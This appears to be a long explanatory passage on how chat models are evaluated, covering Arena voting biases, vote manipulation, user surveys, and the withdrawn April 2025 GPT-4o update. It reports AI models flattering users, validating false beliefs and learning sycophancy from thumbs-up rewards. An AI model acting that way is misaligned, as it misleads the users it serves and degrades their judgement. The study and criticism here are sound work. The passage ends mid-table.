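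Style has a larger effect. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured it by adding the answers' length, headings, bold text and lists to the rating calculation. They estimated how much each feature helps an answer win, then rated the models with those estimated effects removed. They divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-word difference counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 words than between answers of 20 and 40.

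Response length had the largest effect on votes. After the correction, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena applied the correction to it in April 2025.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to sort answers by tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That is a lead of about 100 rating points, five times the gain from choosing the luckiest of 27 equal variants. Some of the lead may reflect quality, because better models may also have written more positive answers. When Arena added tone and emojis to the style correction, the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. A developer tuning a model for Arena therefore has more to gain from an appealing tone than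 from picking a lucky variant, and the gain from tone will persist as new votes come in.

These corrections are estimated from votes that people happened to cast, and they can remove too much. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case its length is a sign of quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would give a better answer. The effect of style also varies with the task, so in August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default to its ranking of models that search the web.

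Style may deserve to count if the insurer only wants satisfied staff, but not if it wants correct letters to claimants. Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters usually agreed with experts. But *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of how people and AI models judge answers, found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

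### Dishonest votes

All of the problems so far can arise when every voter is honest, but some voters may want to promote a particular model or damage its rivals. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested such manipulation in an offline simulation of the site. It found that, without defences, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking, which is about as many as Arena now requires before it lists a new model.

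The real site already had defences such as bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. The researchers worked with Arena's developers to add others, such as requiring voters to log in, and calculated that these would make an attack much more expensive. Arena also discards conversations in which the user tries to identify the model, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Such filters work best against crude attacks, because an attacker who votes honestly most of the time looks much like an ordinary user.

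It is unknown how often anyone has manipulated the ranking. Singh and colleagues could not investigate this because LMArena had removed suspicious votes from the data it published.

### The same faults in fixed benchmarks

A developer can also use different versions of a model for different fixed tests, so that the scores in a table don't all describe the same product. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, later told the *Financial Times* that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

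Selective disclosure can also inflate scores on fixed tests, and people outside the company may never know about the other runs. If a model gets half the questions right on a 500-question test, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 4.5 points too high if their mistakes were independent. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual excess is smaller. Correcting the error on a fixed test requires new questions, while a voting site only has to collect new votes.

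Developers can train for both fixed tests and Arena votes. A fixed test is easier to train for because its questions stay the same and may end up in the training data, a particular problem for coding benchmarks. Arena's users keep writing new prompts, so a developer can learn the usual topics and the style users prefer, but only some of the exact questions.

Style bias affects fixed tests if an AI model grades the answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. They may favor long answers even more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected one such test for answer length, which raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

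A multiple-choice test with an answer key gives no credit for a likeable style and has no votes to rig, but formatting can still affect the score. Artificial Analysis at first rejected some correct answers from the Llama 4 models because they began with "The best answer is". After it changed its marking rules, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 with no change to the model.

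## Which chat assistants satisfy their users

An Arena vote compares two answers, but daily users of an assistant also react to its speed, price, layout and refusals. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of how satisfied people were with seven assistants as whole products.

### A survey of seven assistants

The survey drew 388 responses, mostly through Reddit groups about technology. The satisfaction figures come from a second wave of 237 people, because the first version of the questionnaire did not list DeepSeek or Mistral. Nearly 80% of respondents used an AI assistant daily, and software developers were the largest group.

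Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, their overall satisfaction with each assistant they had used in the past six months. They also rated how well each assistant did six kinds of task and how important nine factors, such as answer quality and value for money, had been in their choice.

| Assistant | Number of ratings | Mean satisfaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
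| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

The top three assistants scored almost the same. A test across all seven found a difference, mainly because of Llama's low score, but no two assistants differed reliably after the researchers corrected for making 21 comparisons.

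Claude and ChatGPT tied, but the sample is too small to show that their users were equally satisfied. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the 95% interval for Claude's lead over ChatGPT runs from about −0.33 to 0.37 points. The true gap could therefore be as large as the one the survey found between ChatGPT and Gemini.

Users gave different reasons for choosing each product. ChatGPT's users gave the most weight to its interface (4.06 out of 5) and less to the quality of its answers (3.55). Word of mouth mattered most to DeepSeek's users, suitability for work to Claude's, and content policy to Grok's. These are users' own explanations, which may be wrong. Most of the women on the speed dates, for example, mistakenly thought the profile had been the better guide.

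### Does capability stop mattering?

Awan and colleagues suggest that the leading models are capable enough that interface, style and price may matter more than a few extra points on a test. Their survey cannot establish this because it includes no benchmark scores to compare with the ratings, and the tie could also have other explanations.

User ratings can understate the difference between two assistants because people rate only the products they have chosen to use. Suppose everyone tries assistants P and Q, and their ratings follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 3.5 for P and 3.0 for Q. If people keep using only the assistants they would rate at least 3, the remaining users' ratings will average 4.0 for P and 3.8 for Q. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 points, and most of the difference shows up in the number of users instead, since 69% of people keep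 P and only 50% keep Q.

In the survey, daily users of ChatGPT rated it 3.89 on average, while less frequent users rated it 3.28. People who had used it for longer were also slightly happier with it. One would expect both differences if disappointed users leave.

The gap was much bigger between the 100 people whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT, who gave it an average of 4.16, and the 39 who had started with another assistant, who gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suspect that people judge later assistants against their first one. Alternatively, many people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have already stopped using it. In either case, ChatGPT's average depends heavily on how many of its users started with it. That share was 72%, while only 29% of Claude's users had started with Claude. If ChatGPT's share had also been 29%, its average would have been about 3.2.

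An overall rating can also hide differences that users notice in how well assistants do particular tasks. For technical work, Claude's users rated it 4.00 and Gemini's users rated it 3.19, a far wider gap than the one in overall satisfaction.

Arena votes allow a more direct test of the threshold. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had an AI model grade the factual accuracy of about 257,000 answers from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, length and formatting affected people's votes. They estimate that, between two otherwise similar answers, a typical voter prefers a 10 to a 7 in 57% of cases and a 7 to a 3 in 73%. Accuracy therefore matters less among good answers, but there is no threshold above which it stops mattering. An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, so that much extra length affects votes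 slightly more than an increase in accuracy from 7 to 10.

Benchmark scores were also still somewhat related to votes. After Fradkin and colleagues controlled for accuracy and style, scoring ten points higher on an index of seven benchmarks was associated with an advantage large enough to win 53% of votes.

### Twenty models without their names

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to do two everyday tasks they came up with themselves, for up to ten minutes each, with one of 20 models. Participants neither chose their model nor knew which one it was, so they could not favour a product they had picked themselves. They privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply, and an AI model sorted these reactions. Overall, 72% of the reactions expressed clear approval, ranging from about 55% to 82% for individual models.

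Jin and colleagues' ranking has little to do with how advanced the models were. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, came first. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, came fifth, ahead of GPT-5.4 in ninth place and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13th. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came last, with an unusually large share of complaints that its answers covered too much or too little.

Jin and colleagues give no capability scores for the 20 models, but comparing each company's most advanced model with its smaller or cheaper ones offers a rough check. The most advanced model had the higher approval rate in three of the seven such pairs from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, about what would be expected by chance. Anthropic's three models ranked in reverse order of capability, with Haiku first, Sonnet second and Opus third.

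Small samples may have distorted the ranking. Fourteen of the models had only 30 to 36 users each, and a model with 30 users received about 170 reactions. Its approval rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points if all those reactions were independent, and about 8 points if each person approved of either everything or nothing. Among 20 equally good models with 30 users each, chance alone would typically put the top model 13 points above the bottom one in the first case and 31 points in the second. The actual gap was about 27 points, so it is unclear how much of it reflects real differences between the models. The two models with the most users, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished ninth and seventh, as one might expect if small samples produced many of the highest and lowest rates.

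The tasks were also fairly easy. Many people planned trips or meals, and only about 7% of conversations concerned technology. A threshold is most plausible for tasks like these, where a cheap model may do everything the user wants.

The 2025 survey was at best a weak forecast of these reactions. Across the most advanced models from each of the seven companies, the rank correlation between survey satisfaction and approval in *ThoughtTrace* is about 0.41. A random order would do at least that well nearly one time in five. The agreement comes entirely from Mistral and Llama, which were at the bottom of both lists. Among the other five, the correlation is about −0.6, with Claude first in the survey and last in *ThoughtTrace*, so the survey would not have helped a buyer choose among the leading assistants in this case. This is a harsh test, because the companies had released new models in the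 meantime and nearly a third of Claude's users in the survey were developers.

The private notes also contained dissatisfaction that a company would miss if it read only its users' messages. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations. One person asked for a three-day gym routine and was annoyed to receive nutrition tips as well, but their next message only asked for a diet plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when asked to guess this person's reaction, guessed that they were satisfied. One weakness of the notes is that people who know they must explain their reactions may form stronger opinions than they otherwise would.

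### Rising standards

The simplest forecast of satisfaction is that an unchanged product will go on pleasing people as much as before. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. They tracked how often voters chose "both are bad". In their account, a voter does so when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept.

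For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which is fast given the average share of 17.1%. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period. Across those pairs, it went from 15.5% to 23.3%, with about five months between the average early vote and the average late one.

Comparing each pair of models with itself over time rules out changes in the mix of models as the cause. The rise was nearly as large after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions explain little of it. On easy English prompts it was 1.30 points a month. Returning voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of fussier people can't be the whole explanation. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote.

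The newcomers had presumably picked up their standards from AI they had used elsewhere. The change seems gradual, because meeting a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next.

Some doubt remains about the cause. The voting records do not include the prompts, so questions may have become harder in ways that the difficulty labels missed. The records also identify voters only by network address, which several people may share. A voter who notices more faults looks the same in the data as one whose standards have risen.

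Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. During 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. So old votes can still predict which of two models people will prefer, but they will overstate how satisfied people will be with either.

Rising standards can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose voters reject an assistant's answers 15% of the time in January and its successor's answers 20% of the time in July. If rising standards add 1.71 percentage points a month to an assistant's rejection rate, voters would have rejected the old assistant's answers about 25% of the time by July, so the successor is better.

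Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the test and subtracting the rise in their rejection rates. They tried this on 18 models, using only votes on other models to estimate the rise. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without it, 17 of the 18 models would have seemed to be getting worse.

Rising standards also complicate the idea of a capability threshold, because an assistant must keep improving to stay above it. Models on Arena improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that one from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers slightly more often at the end (20.6%) than at the start (19.4%).

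### The average user and the individual

Even an up-to-date average may be a poor guide for one person. In the data that Fradkin and colleagues used, differences between models' average grades accounted for 9% of the variance in accuracy. The other 91% came from differences among answers by the same model, since a model might do well on one prompt and badly on the next. The benchmark index correlated at 0.66 with the models' average grades, so it would explain only about 4% of the variation from one answer to another.

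This does not make averages useless, because luck evens out over many answers. If a user's prompts were a random sample of Arena's, the share of variance due to differences between models after $n$ answers would be

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.91/n}$$

That is about 50% after ten answers and 91% after 100. But few people's prompts are a random sample. A lawyer who asks only about contracts may keep running into a weakness that hardly affects the model's average, and further answers about contracts will not cancel it out.

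These grades also measure accuracy, as judged by an AI model, and leave out users' tastes. A typical voter slightly prefers answers with tables and emojis, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of people prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emojis. They simulated 1,000 users with such tastes choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users were better off with another model.

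The model with the best average rating is often not a person's favourite, but users lose fairly little by choosing it. Giving each simulated user their own best model would win only 55% of votes against giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro. Picking the best of the ten models' answers for each user and prompt would win 65%. The models picked this way had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so choosing by benchmark score would have missed this gain.

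Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro about the user's preferences worked about as well, and its responses were predicted to win 68% of votes. Much of that gain came from adding links for people who like them, and a link raises the predicted share whether or not it works.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a person's tastes stay the same. The Arena data rarely show which votes came from the same person, so some apparent differences between people may be differences in what one person wants on different occasions.

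In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average rank correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings, but only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail most users.

Noise could explain much of this. The users entered an average of 59 prompts each, which gives each model only about six battles if they are spread evenly over 20 models. A win rate from six battles has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even someone with average tastes would produce a jumbled ranking. The Bradley–Terry model is especially unreliable with so few votes, because it can give an unlimited rating to a model that has won its only two battles.

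A few dozen votes may be more useful for learning which features a person likes than for ranking 20 models. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a system that starts with the average user's tastes and adjusts its estimates of how much a particular person values features such as length, tables and accuracy. After 40 choices, it had gained 58% of the extra benefit of knowing that person's tastes exactly.

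## The GPT-4o update and what approval ratings reward

Training a model to give responses people like also trains it to agree with them, because people like to be agreed with. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

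### From release to withdrawal

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in *The New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many versions of the GPT-4o update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. The company then ran A/B tests, giving randomly chosen users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

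OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT kept giving them unearned praise. When one person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

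That version, called GG and released in late March, had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The two reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and the reporters' list cannot show how common such crises were or how many ChatGPT caused.

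### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had when it decided to release the update.

| Signal | What it covered | Result | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Favoured release |
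| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | High scores | Could have blocked release, but did not cover sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update | Decided the matter |
| Expert testers | Impressions from long sessions with the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off | Overruled |

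OpenAI says that none of its expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI heard an objection before release and gave more weight to the A/B tests.

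The fixed tests missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Product documentation would not have helped a buyer either. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so anyone who relied on it would have expected HH to avoid it.

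The testers were right about this update, but that does not make them reliable forecasters. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that models often feel odd to the people testing them and that it is hard to say what is wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, but its account covers only the update that failed, so it does not show how often testers had objected to updates that turned out well.

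The A/B tests may also have measured approval accurately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the average user may have continued to like HH. OpenAI's mistake was to assume that if the tests predicted users would like HH, it would also benefit them.

An A/B test can easily miss rare harm, even if someone is looking for it. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania among 0.07% of users, or 70 in 100,000. If a new version raised that share by a fifth, a test with 100,000 users in each group would show about 70 cases in one group and 84 in the other. The difference of 14 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 12, so it could easily be chance.

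### How approval entered the training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals, each with its own weight, include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users.

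A simple case with two signals shows how this could make a model more sycophantic even though the older signal still opposes flattery. Let the total reward be

$$R = (1-w)R_{\text{primary}} + wR_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' feedback. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If $w$ is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If $w$ is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The change comes at a weight of one third, beyond which training rewards flattery.

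These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same mechanism. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Feedback may not have been the only cause. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

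Lambert suspects that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned too well how to get high scores from it. He also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down when they are frustrated, so it usually marks a real failure, but their reasons for pressing thumbs-up are less obvious. He quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as happens on Chatbot Arena. Someone who has just described their own quarrel or business plan has a personal stake in the answer that an outside judge lacks.

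The A/B test then used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings again. A version trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved, so OpenAI had less independent evidence for the update than its list of signals suggests.

### The promised changes

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI added that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also test for sycophancy before each release, take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

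OpenAI published results from the sycophancy tests in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On conversations that resembled real use and could elicit a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

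Here the fixed test correctly predicted the direction of the change and came fairly close on its size. The comparison is rough, because a score on selected prompts is different from a share of ordinary answers, and OpenAI called the online figures preliminary. This A/B test was also more informative than the one in April, because it measured sycophancy directly rather than whether users liked the answers.

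Some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI said it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum. In October, OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says this work reduced undesirable responses by 65–80% and introduces new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance.

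Commercial pressure continued that same month, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had beaten its rivals on measures that included whether users came back daily.

### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, including how users rated conversations that may have harmed them. They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

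A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or the user might leave every moral judgment or most of their decisions to Claude. Helping with a minor decision, such as whether to send a message now, would count as mild.

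One Claude model first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations that were moderate or severe, so the study probably missed some.

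For conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, the model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user thanking Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy or regretting having sent a message that Claude drafted. The rates below come from the December sample, and the approval results come from a separate set of rated conversations.

| What was at risk | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs of actual distortion |
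|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

Signs of harm appeared in only about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and in about one in 50 of those with similar potential to distort actions. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

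These signs do not confirm harm. Anthropic calls them "reasonable evidence (but not confirmation)" that people had acted on what Claude told them. The researchers saw only single conversations and interviewed no one, so a user who claimed to have ended a relationship might not have done so. They could also have missed a lot, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

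The approval results come from more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most conversations have no rating. Anthropic expects people to rate those that stand out as especially helpful or especially bad, so the sample probably contains too many of both. This may be why it included signs of distorted value judgments when the larger December sample had none. Selective rating also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but this could have happened because Claude made fewer basic mistakes. People would then have sent fewer complaints about them, and other kinds of conversation would have made up more of the sample.

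Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average, for all three types. In conversations where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, approval was well below average. The study compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time, and it partly selected the second group for expressing regret. The lower approval therefore may not show that people correct their ratings once they have seen the consequences.

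Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that signs of distorted actions and value judgments often include expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", which would explain the low approval. A user who sent a message Claude drafted and was happy with the result would show no regret, so the study might not count them among those who had acted.

The exception for false beliefs has the same weakness in reverse. The signs of a distorted belief include statements such as "you've opened my eyes", so we would expect these users to approve. The result still shows that people can act on a false belief and remain grateful for it. Users in this group cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held their false beliefs afterwards.

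Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training favours disempowering answers, as users' ratings do. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each and selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers among those selected changed little as the groups grew. The scoring model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, therefore favoured disempowering answers less than thumbs-up data would suggest, but it also did little to discourage them.

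### Experiments with sycophantic advice

Observational data cannot show how the same people would have rated a franker answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this with three experiments on a total of 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with GPT-4o. Each person was randomly assigned a version of the model that took their side or one that opposed them.

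Participants given the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Many described the sycophantic model as fair or objective.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person facing it to be in the wrong. They read one AI-written answer and then wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who read a frank answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one.

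Calling these effects harmful requires some assumptions. The forum had at least given a verdict on the imagined dilemmas, but nobody judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured only intentions, so what people did afterwards is unknown.

The study also used a harsh comparison model, instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). People may have rated it lower because they disliked being scolded, in which case the results would overstate their preference for flattery. The researchers did not include a neutral version because readers often took neutral answers as approval.

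In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral version, and they followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which validation could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

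People who talked with the sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and felt better after them. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the AI remembered nothing between sessions. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not detectably differ in general well-being.

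The loss was small, and it came from one of many measures, which the researchers had registered in advance as exploratory. But ratings of the AI would not show this kind of loss. Someone who enjoys talking to friends a little less has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot, so their ratings may not become more critical over time.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. The sycophantic version would therefore have done less well if people had been asked which AI was most useful rather than which they wanted to keep talking to.

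### Ratings at once and reports after consequences

The women on the speed dates rated each date after it was over, but a user who presses thumbs-up on receiving advice is rating it before the quarrel or job application it was meant to help with. The rating can therefore be an accurate record of how the conversation felt and still be a poor forecast of whether the advice will help.

A report made after the advice has had its effect could include what the first rating leaves out, but only if the user notices the effect and connects it with the assistant. Someone who sends a message the assistant wrote and is blocked an hour later can easily do both. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy does not notice the error, and someone who never apologised to a friend may blame the friend for the rift. In these cases, a later report may be no better than an immediate rating, and could be worse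 if the person has since grown more confident.

The expert testers objected to the GPT-4o update before it was released, and many users objected within hours of release. Their reports were more useful than the A/B results because they described what was wrong. A thumbs-up count combines accuracy, speed, tone and flattery in one number, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

The evidence therefore supports preferring later reports for consequences that users can recognise, but less strongly than the reversal in Claude's ratings first suggests. A better test would ask the same people about the same advice twice, once straight away and once after they had acted on it or decided not to. It would compare both answers with a separate measure of what happened, such as the other person's account of a quarrel. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that measured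 later well-being, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit.

Later reports are also a biased sample if users have to volunteer them. Suppose 10,000 people send messages that an assistant drafted, and 20% of the messages go badly. If 30% of the disappointed users return to complain and 5% of the satisfied ones return to say thanks, the developer will receive 600 complaints and 400 thanks, so 60% of the reports will be negative even though 80% of the messages went well. Asking a random sample of users a week later would remove most of this bias if most of them replied. It would not reveal the users' false beliefs, which someone else would have to check for.

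## Medical AI: exam scores, validation records and results in use

In medicine, researchers can check test scores and users' opinions against a separate measure, because doctors can agree in advance on the right answer to a case or find out later whether the patient recovered. Chat models do very well on medical licensing exams, and one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, to test whether a model that can give the right answer helps ordinary people find it. They published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

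### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions a patient in each scenario should consider.

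Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through up to two scenarios each, as though they had the symptoms at home. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. Each response named a course of action and the medical conditions that led the participant to choose it. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

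The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group, which worked without a model, chose the right action about as often as the people who had one, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a third of the people with a model had succeeded, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

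The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to be right. The gap was about 60 percentage points for naming conditions, but about 13 for choosing a course of action, where each response had only one answer.

### Where the conversations broke down

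The models and their users lost correct answers in two places, as the results for each model show.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one to the user | Relevant conditions per user response (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
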